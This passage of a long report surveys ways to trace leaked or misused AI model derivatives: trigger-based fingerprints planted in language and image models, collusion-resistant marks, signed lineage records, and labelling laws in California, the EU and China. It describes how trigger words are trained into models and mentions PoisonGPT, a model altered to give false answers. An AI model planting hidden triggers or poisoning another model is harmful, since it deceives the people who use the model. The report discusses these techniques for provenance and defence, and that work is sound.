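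Other trials deal with federated learning, where a central server combines the training that each participant, or client, does on its own data. Any client could leak the shared model. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) marks each client's copy by changing the list of numbers that a language model stores for a word or word fragment. The server trains one such list to trigger a chosen response, then copies it to a different word for each client, so one client's copy might respond to "heron" and another's to "anvil". In Llama 2 7B, this changes only 4,096 of the model's roughly seven billion numbers.

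The server picks each client's word by hashing the client's digital signature, so two clients can end up with the same word. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the chance that at least two of ten clients share a word is about 0.14%, but among 1,000 clients we would expect about 16 pairs to share one. Zhao and colleagues allow several trigger words per client, which would make it much rarer for two clients to have all the same words.

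An image generator can put a mark in every picture it makes, without needing a trigger. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) add a small module to the generator's decoder. Two helper networks turn a recipient's 48-bit mark into settings for this module, so a new copy can be marked without further training.

*FedOT* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) also uses 48 bits, for an image generator that clients train together. It trains a separate decoder for each client, which takes about five minutes. The first 16 bits are the same for every client and show that the model belongs to the group, while the other 32 identify the client. This is the simplest form of the prefix-and-suffix design, with a single issuer assigning both parts.

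### Identifying the recipient

A developer who has a suspect model's weights can read a PPMoE codeword in two ways. One is to run the triggers and see which experts the router chooses. The other is to subtract the base model's weights and estimate how much of each of the 64 modules the difference contains. In unaltered copies, the estimate was above 0.9998 for modules that were present and about 0.0001 for the rest. Liu and colleagues tried both methods on five models with up to 10,000 recipients and traced every copy to the right recipient.

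Reading a codeword from text takes more work. The developer sends eight prompts for each trigger, 128 in all, and collects up to 32 tokens of each answer. It then builds trial copies from its own modules and checks which one best predicts the suspect model's answers. Trying all 4.3 billion codewords is impractical, so the developer starts with a guess for each symbol, tries the alternatives one position at a time, and stops when no change improves the match.

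Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 copies of each of the five models, using prompts from three text collections. They recovered the complete codeword in 234 of the 240 tests, and in 239 when the service also returned the first token's probabilities. The suspect models always output the most likely next token, whereas many real services add randomness.

A final check accepts a codeword only if the trial copy predicts the suspect's answers better than the unmarked base model does. The check correctly rejected all five unmarked base models, but five is far too few to show the low false accusation rate that a list of 10,000 recipients would need.

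Hot-Swap MarkBoard needs only inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues gave 1,000 copies different ten-bit signatures and identified every one. Ten bits allow only 1,024 signatures, of which the method uses at most 1,022, so nearly every signature belonged to somebody. If a single bit were misread, the result would usually point to an innocent recipient. A longer signature leaves more unused values between the real ones, and Zhang and colleagues also embedded 28 bits, enough for about 268 million copies. (They give the capacity of ten bits as up to 10,000 copies, which is about ten times too high.)

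In the main tests of EmbTracker, which had ten clients, a client's own trigger worked at least 95% of the time, while other clients' triggers generally worked less than 10% of the time. Zhao and colleagues accuse a client only if its trigger works at least 90% of the time and every other client's trigger works less often than that. Otherwise they accuse nobody, as Moulin requires.

FedOT and the method by Fei and colleagues can work from a picture alone, so they suit an investigator who has found a harmful image but not the service behind it. Fei and colleagues read more than 99.5% of the bits correctly. In the version of FedOT that Cheng and colleagues recommend, the group mark passed the test in 96% of cases, and the detector read 91% of the client bits correctly. With 32 client bits, 91% is about 29 correct, whereas an unrelated client's mark would match about 16 by chance. Cheng and colleagues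 tried 5, 10 and 20 clients and found little difference.

FedOT's group check is less convincing for a single picture. Cheng and colleagues require 69% of the bits to match and report a false positive rate of 0.1%. But for a 16-bit group mark, 69% means at least 12 matching bits. If unmarked pictures give random readings, about 3.8% of them would pass, and the next step would then name the client with the closest mark. Requiring several pictures from the same source to agree would reduce this risk.

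### What the marks cost and what they survive

Models with PPMoE marks kept 96.9% of their original accuracy on average across tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and reading comprehension. Reading comprehension scores fell from 45.7% to 38.3% for the DeepSeek model but rose from 63.8% to 67.3% for the Qwen model. With only three marked copies of each model, some of this variation may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report smaller losses, under half a percentage point for image classifiers.

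Ordinary fine-tuning had little effect on PPMoE's marks. After 300 training steps, the developer could still read at least 98% of the positions from the router's choices, and all of them from the outputs. However, each step used only two examples, so training covered at most 600. Many public derivatives have had far more training, and the Alpaca test by Nasery and colleagues is closer to what a typical hobbyist might do.

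PPMoE's marks also largely survived quantization to 4 bits. Two of the more careful rounding methods left every position readable in all the models they could be applied to. Simple rounding of the marked weights left at least 84% of the positions readable from outputs.

The developer can still identify a copy that has lost a few positions, because most of the 4.3 billion codewords are unassigned. In one robustness test, between 23% and 31% of the positions could no longer be read from the router's choices, but the developer could identify at least 90% of the copies among 10,000 recipients.

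A ten-bit signature has only 1,024 possible values, so 1,000 copies leave almost none spare for catching errors. Zhang and colleagues read more than 99% of the bits correctly after further fine-tuning. If 1% of bits are wrong and the errors are independent, all ten bits are right in only about 90% of copies (0.99¹⁰). Up to a tenth of the copies could therefore be traced to the wrong person or to nobody.

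### When recipients combine their copies

Liu and colleagues also tested whether they could trace a model that several recipients had made by averaging their copies. If half the group has symbol 1 at a position and half has symbol 3, the averaged weights contain about half of each symbol's module. A developer with the weights can estimate these shares at all 16 positions, then look for a set of recipients whose codewords would produce them.

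The table gives the largest groups that this method traced in every trial. The larger bank of modules uses 16 symbols and 12 positions.

| Recipients | 64 modules: all members found | 64 modules: at least one found | 192 modules: all members found | 192 modules: at least one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 64 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 8 | 50 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |

The traceable group shrinks because a longer list of recipients contains many more possible groups. There are about 75 million ways to choose five people from 100, but about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five from 10,000. With more possible groups, two of them are more likely to produce the same shares. When the evidence fits several groups and does not identify a culprit, the developer accuses nobody.

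PPMoE traced eight colluders with only 16 positions, far fewer than the theory would suggest. The shorter form of the Tardos code needs about 1,600 positions to handle ten colluders among 1,000 recipients, but it works whatever the colluders do, within the marking assumption. Liu and colleagues tested only plain averaging and had the weights, which reveal the share of each symbol. Their figures therefore don't show how many colluders the developer could trace if the group combined its copies differently, or if only outputs were available.

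Fei and colleagues instead try to make the combined model useless. They rearrange and rescale the numbers inside each copy's added module so that the changes cancel out within that copy. As a simple example, one copy might multiply a value by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies it by −2 and then by −3. Both copies multiply the value by 6 overall, but averaging them gives 0 at each step, so the combined model multiplies it by 0.

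In their test on Stable Diffusion 2, combining two copies raised the FID, an image-quality measure where lower is better, from 23 to 79. Hot-Swap MarkBoard has a similar safeguard. When Zhang and colleagues swapped branches between two copies of a small language model, its score on a reasoning benchmark fell from 71.5 to 30.1.

Spoiling the combined model discourages collusion but doesn't identify the colluders. Fei and colleagues chose this approach partly because they doubt that a mark the size of theirs can hold a tracing code.

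### What happens when the model is public

All six methods are for a distributor that has a list of recipients, gives each a different copy, and wants to know whose copy leaked.

| Trial | Recipients | Evidence needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasery and colleagues | 2,048 in the collusion test | Answers to prompts | The owner marks each host's copy differently |
| Liu and colleagues | 10,000 with the weights; 16 copies of each model from text | Weights or answers to prompts | The unmarked model and the triggers stay secret |
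| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 | Answers to trigger inputs | The owner issues every copy |
| Cheng and colleagues | 5, 10 and 20 | Generated images | A trusted server marks each client's copy |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 in the main tests | Answers to prompts | The server is trusted and clients do not collude |
| Fei and colleagues | Two colluders in the test above | Generated images | The provider registers users and keeps its marking and reading networks private |

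If a developer releases a model as one public file on Hugging Face, no list can link marks to recipients, because everyone who downloads the file gets the same weights and the same mark. Even a code with 4.3 billion possible values cannot distinguish the copies when the developer has used only one value. For a single public release, Nasery and colleagues recommend many triggers as a way to detect hosts that break the licence. They propose different triggers for each copy only when the owner shares the model with separate hosts.

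The unmarked model also has to stay private, since anyone who can get it has no need for a marked copy. Liu and colleagues state this assumption, but they tested their method on models whose unmarked weights are already public, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Google's Gemma. The experiments show that the method works on models of this kind, but it can't be relied on to trace users of those particular models, because nobody can recall the unmarked copies already in circulation.

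A platform could in principle mark each copy of a new model as users download it. At 3.2 seconds per copy, one desktop computer could prepare a million copies in about 37 days. But the platform would have to know who downloaded each copy, and gated models account for only a small share of downloads. Each copy would also have a different hash, so users could no longer check theirs against a single published value.

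Reposting would undo much of the benefit. As the LLaMA leak showed, one recipient's copy can quickly reach thousands of people, and their copies would all carry that recipient's mark. The same would happen without any wrongdoing if a popular repackaging group quantized its copy and published the result. The mark would correctly identify the group, but the group may not know who runs the model.

Marks in distributed copies also don't distinguish between the derivatives that strangers make from the same copy. Suppose a company gives differently marked copies to 50 partners, one partner's copy leaks, and 300 people fine-tune it. If the mark survives, all 300 derivatives carry that partner's codeword. An investigator who reads the codeword from a criminal service's model learns which copy the model came from, but not which of the 300 derivatives it is. The derivatives don't get their own marks,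 because the company holds the modules and never sees the new models.

### Marks in a second generation

To tell those derivatives apart, each maker would have to add another mark without erasing the partner's. Only Zhao and colleagues tested something close to this, in an EmbTracker experiment where a simulated client used the same method to add its own mark to the copy it had received. Afterwards, the issuer's trigger still worked 98.4% of the time and the client's 99.7%.

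The two marks do not show which was added first. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a timestamp to the signed message behind each trigger and registering it with a trusted authority, so that the earlier date would settle a dispute.

Zhao and colleagues used one client and one added mark to test whether a new mark would disrupt the old one. Their experiment was not designed to tell siblings apart, and they did not pass the model on to a third party. In the other trials, the researchers did any further training themselves and checked only whether the original mark survived. None of the six trials followed marked copies through derivatives that independent developers had made and marked, so there is no measurement of how often an investigator could read both generations' marks from such a derivative.

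## Registries, signatures and legal duties to identify a model

An identifier can also be kept in a public record outside the model. Fine-tuning cannot erase this record, and keeping it does not reduce the model's accuracy. But the record helps an investigator only if they can match it to the misused model, which usually requires access to the weights.

### File hashes and signed lineage records

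The simplest record is the weights file's hash, the short code described earlier, which changes completely with any edit to the file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop added to the sentence, it begins with ef537f25. Among 2.9 million different files, roughly one for each model on Hugging Face, the chance that any two share a hash by accident is less than 1 in 10⁶⁴.

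A hash identifies a file rather than a model. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash, even if the model behaves identically. The hash also carries no information about ancestry.

A maker can supply the ancestry by publishing a record that contains two hashes, the model's own and its parent's, and signing it. The maker signs with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Suppose a company releases a base model, a hospital fine-tunes it on medical questions, and a hobbyist quantizes the hospital's version. With invented and shortened hashes, the records might look like this:

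| Model | Its own hash | Its parent's hash | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | d41f | None | The company |
| Medical fine-tune | 7a90 | d41f | The hospital |
| Quantized version | c3e8 | 7a90 | The hobbyist |

An investigator who seizes a copy of the quantized model can hash it, find the hobbyist's record under c3e8, and follow the parent hashes back to the hospital and the company. The record for another fine-tune of the base model would also list d41f as the parent, but the fine-tune would have a different hash. The records identify both the family and the individual model, as the prefix-and-suffix identifier does. They also stay the same length at every generation, because each ancestor has its own record. A merged model's record would list several parents.

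The signatures prove that the holder of each key signed those hashes and that nobody has altered the records since. They do not prove that the hobbyist made the quantized model, because anyone can download a file, hash it and sign the result. They also do not prove that this model came from the hospital's model, because a signer can name any parent. An investigator with both files can test the claimed descent by comparing their weights.

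If the hobbyist signs nothing, c3e8 matches no record, and the investigator has to compare weights even to find the family. An embedded identifier is more useful in this case because a model can inherit its parent's mark without its maker's cooperation. If someone later fine-tunes the hobbyist's model and signs a record that lists c3e8 as the parent, the chain of records resumes after a gap. The investigator then knows the unrecorded model's hash but not who made it.

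An operator can also break the link between a model and its signature in seconds by changing one weight. Comparing weights would still identify the original if someone has kept a copy, but a registry that stores only hashes could not make that comparison.

When an operator keeps a model's weights private, an investigator has no file to hash. The operator could state a hash, but might be running a different model. Hardware that signs the hash of whatever model it loads could provide the "model version attestation" that Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe as missing, but a criminal operator would have to choose to use it.

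### What current records identify

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, launched version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) write in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that it supports models of any format and size. Google (2025) explains that the tool treats a model as a folder of files. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool verifies a model by checking the signature, then hashing the files again and comparing the results with the signed hashes.

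Signers can use their own keys or certificates, or Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the person verifying a model specifies the expected identity and the login provider that vouches for it. A valid Sigstore signature therefore shows that the signer controlled a particular account, which may be pseudonymous. Sigstore also records each signing event in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.

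The tool's designers mainly wanted to detect tampering. Google (2023) cites PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a security firm altered an open model to give a false answer and uploaded it under a name resembling the original developer's. With signing, such a model would either fail verification or be traceable to its signer. A criminal service that advertises its own "uncensored" model isn't impersonating anyone, so its customers have no signature to check.

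An OpenSSF signature identifies the exact derivative but does not currently name its parent. The documentation for version 1.1.1 mentions a future plan to store information from the model card in the signed record. The Coalition for Secure AI has a similar goal in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), subtitled "Building towards tamper-proof ML metadata records".

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a piece of software contains. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, cover AI models. Since version 3.0, SPDX has had an AI profile with fields for a model's type, training and limitations. SPDX's general fields can hold hashes and links between ancestors and descendants. CycloneDX has a component type for machine learning models, a field for hashes and a "pedigree" section that can list ancestors. Either format could record the three-generation chain above if makers filled in those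 fields. A record with only a name and version number identifies the model less reliably, because another maker can use the same name and number.

Hugging Face's base_model field, which holds the parent tag described earlier, identifies only the parent's page, not the version that the maker used. The platform's version-control system already gives every revision its own hash, so Hugging Face could ask uploaders to include the hash of the parent version they used.

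| Record | Identifies the exact derivative? | Names the parent? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF signature | Yes, by the hashes of its files | No |
| SPDX with AI profile | Yes, if the maker includes hashes | Optional, and can include a hash |
| CycloneDX | Yes, if the maker includes hashes | Optional, and can include a hash |
| Hugging Face's base_model field | No | Yes, by page name only |

### Proving how a model was trained

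A signed record contains only its maker's claim about the model's parent. Proof of training would replace that claim with evidence that a stated training process turned the parent's weights into the child's.

In one approach, the maker saves checkpoints during training and records the order of the training examples. A verifier then repeats some of the steps and checks that the weights change as recorded. Rerunning 5% of the steps takes about 5% as much computation as the original training, and the verifier has to see the data. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets the maker prove the calculation was correct without revealing the data or weights.

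Zero-knowledge proofs take much more computation to produce, although checking one takes less than a second. In *Zero-knowledge proofs of training for deep neural networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one step for an 8-billion-weight model would take 200 hours, and a fine-tune of 1,000 steps would take about 23 years.

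Casper and colleagues call such proofs computationally prohibitive for training runs with billions of weights and trillions of data points. They add that the certificates would require systems to issue, store and verify them. Current research mostly covers simple claims, such as whether the training included certain data. Even a proof that required little computation would depend on the maker's cooperation and would not show who later ran the model.

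### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024 and amended it in 2025 through AB 853. The act took effect in August 2026, and SB 1000 rewrote much of it on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect.

The Act requires a "latent disclosure", a hidden, machine-readable label, in images, video and audio that an AI system creates or alters. The text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, lists what the label must convey:

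- the provider's name
- the system's name and version information
- the time and date
- "a unique identifier"
- whether the system created or altered the content

Providers must comply only to the extent technically feasible, and the label may link to a website that holds the information.

The Act does not define what the unique identifier identifies. Since it is part of a label on one piece of content, it most naturally refers to that item. The version information is more useful for identifying a derivative, but it need not include a hash. A provider could replace the weights without changing the version name, or give two derivatives the same name.

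The Act's definition of a provider covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. SB 1000 removed the minimum of one million monthly users. Someone who fine-tunes an image generator and offers it on a public website may therefore have to label its images with their own name and the generator's version, though the Act does not mention fine-tuning. If so, the label would distinguish that derivative from others in the same model family. The duty covers only images, video and audio, so it does not apply to text or code from criminal chatbots such as Luciferus.

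SB 1000 also changed the rules for licensees, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A provider must tell licensees about their obligations. If the provider knows an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and distributing it, including any copy or modified version, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, the provider must report the licensee to California's Attorney General.

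These rules could produce records about particular derivatives, but only those the provider already knows about. The Act expressly does not require providers to monitor licensees, and a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download often doesn't know who its licensees are.

From 1 January 2027, a rule in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will forbid hosting platforms from knowingly offering a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures in its output. This could lead a platform to remove a derivative whose maker has disabled its labels. The rule does not require platforms to inspect uploads, number derivatives or record their parent models.

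Large online platforms will also have to detect provenance data in content and show users the name of the AI system that made it. AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026) limits this duty to data that follows widely adopted standards. Where technically feasible, it also forbids platforms from knowingly removing such data.

Labels can still disappear before content reaches a platform. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) notes that taking a screenshot or compressing a file can strip a watermark. Someone can also give a genuine photograph a misleading watermark by passing it through an AI system. According to TechInformed, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets a leading standard for provenance data, acknowledges that people can remove its metadata. Its standard can combine the metadata with a watermark or fingerprint that helps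 a user find a copy stored elsewhere. The recovered metadata identifies the derivative only if the provider included that information.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect them as artificial. It covers text, unlike California's law, and does not exempt open-source systems. But the mark only has to show that AI generated or manipulated the content, and need not identify the provider, version or derivative, or include a content number.

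A voluntary code of practice gives more detailed guidance. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents it as practical steps for meeting duties that apply from 2 August 2026. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the group that worked on the code's marking rules say these rules align with California's Act. Signatories may therefore include information similar to what that Act covers, but Article 50 does not require providers to name the model version.

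The AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and even then has to document only the modification. For a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a full fine-tune would reach that threshold at about 5 trillion tokens. The 10,000-example fine-tunes described earlier use a few million tokens at most, so nearly all hobbyist derivatives fall below it.

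The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to a lineage record. Providers use its documentation form to record the model's name, evidence of authenticity such as a secure hash where available, and the names and versions of any models they modified to make it. This would cover most of the information needed to document the three-generation chain. However, the code is voluntary, the form does not call for the parent models' hashes, and providers do not have to publish it.

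### China's labelling measures

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require service providers to add visible labels to certain content and hidden labels to file metadata. The hidden label must show that the content is synthetic and include a content number and the provider's name or code. An investigator can therefore use it to find the service and perhaps the service's record of that item, but the label need not include the model version.

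If a user asks for content without a visible label, the provider may supply it after explaining the user's responsibilities, but must keep relevant records, including who received the content, for at least six months. These records could identify the end user even if nobody can identify the derivative. The Measures also forbid maliciously removing, altering or forging labels, but an operator outside the system can ignore the ban.

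| Rules | Provider | System version | Item of content | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act | Yes | Yes | Probably, through the unique identifier | Only if its maker gives it a distinct name or version |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No | No | No, only that it is artificial | No |
| China's labelling measures | Yes, by name or code | No | Yes, by number | No |

### Who could assign derivative identifiers

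None of these rules gives every derivative its own identifier, so somebody would have to assign them. A derivative's maker has the best information, because they know which file they started from and what they did to it. They can also sign a private model that no hub will ever see. Hashing a 16-gigabyte file takes an ordinary computer about a minute, which is a small burden even for a hobbyist. But makers can lie about the parent model or decline to take part.

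A hub can identify a derivative without trusting its maker, because it receives the file and can calculate the hash itself. It also has the uploader's account and the time of upload. Google has said it plans to build signing into hubs' upload process. HiddenLayer, a security firm that co-leads the OpenSSF project, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting the standard.

A hub could also compare each upload with its declared parent. If a comparison took one minute, 100,000 uploads a month would need about 1,700 hours of computing, enough to keep just over two machines running continuously. Searching for undeclared parents would take far more computing. The hub would still miss private derivatives and those shared through torrents or other sites.

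The base model's developer could issue numbers to people who register their derivatives, perhaps as a condition of the licence. This would suit a company with a few known partners, but an open-weight developer would have to find and police thousands of strangers. According to the California committee's analysis, TechNet, a technology industry group, objected on related grounds that an earlier version of SB 1000 placed the burden of policing downstream compliance on model developers.

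A public registry could cover several hubs and keep its records after a hub deletes a model. China publishes lists of generative AI services that have filed with regulators, along with their filing numbers. The EU AI Act provides for a database in which many high-risk systems must have a name and an unambiguous reference. Both list services or systems, and neither requires a hash for every derivative. A registry for derivatives would need funding and rules for correcting false claims. A registry that stored only hashes would be cheap to run but could not identify altered copies.

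Privacy is a problem for any of these options. A permanent public record could expose the maker of a lawful but sensitive model, such as one trained to discuss abortion or political dissent. Sigstore's public log may include the signer's email address. A registry could publish a pseudonymous key and release the maker's identity only under a court order, but somebody would have to hold the identities securely. Labels on content can also reveal information about users, so California's Act forbids its verification tools from showing anyone's personal information without that person's express consent.

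Legal duties can burden small developers more than signing a model does. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a month of non-compliance could bring $150,000 in penalties. Because the law no longer has a user threshold, this could apply to a hobbyist with a public image generator. The EU's one-third rule exempts such people, but it leaves most derivatives undocumented.

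It may be most practical for makers to sign the hashes of their model and its parent, for hubs to check both when they can, and for a public log to preserve the record. Hubs could encourage signing with badges for signed models, as Google suggested in 2023, without requiring makers to reveal their legal names. If a hub refused unsigned models, some makers would move to other sites. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home and sells access to it on a hacking forum would not need a hub.
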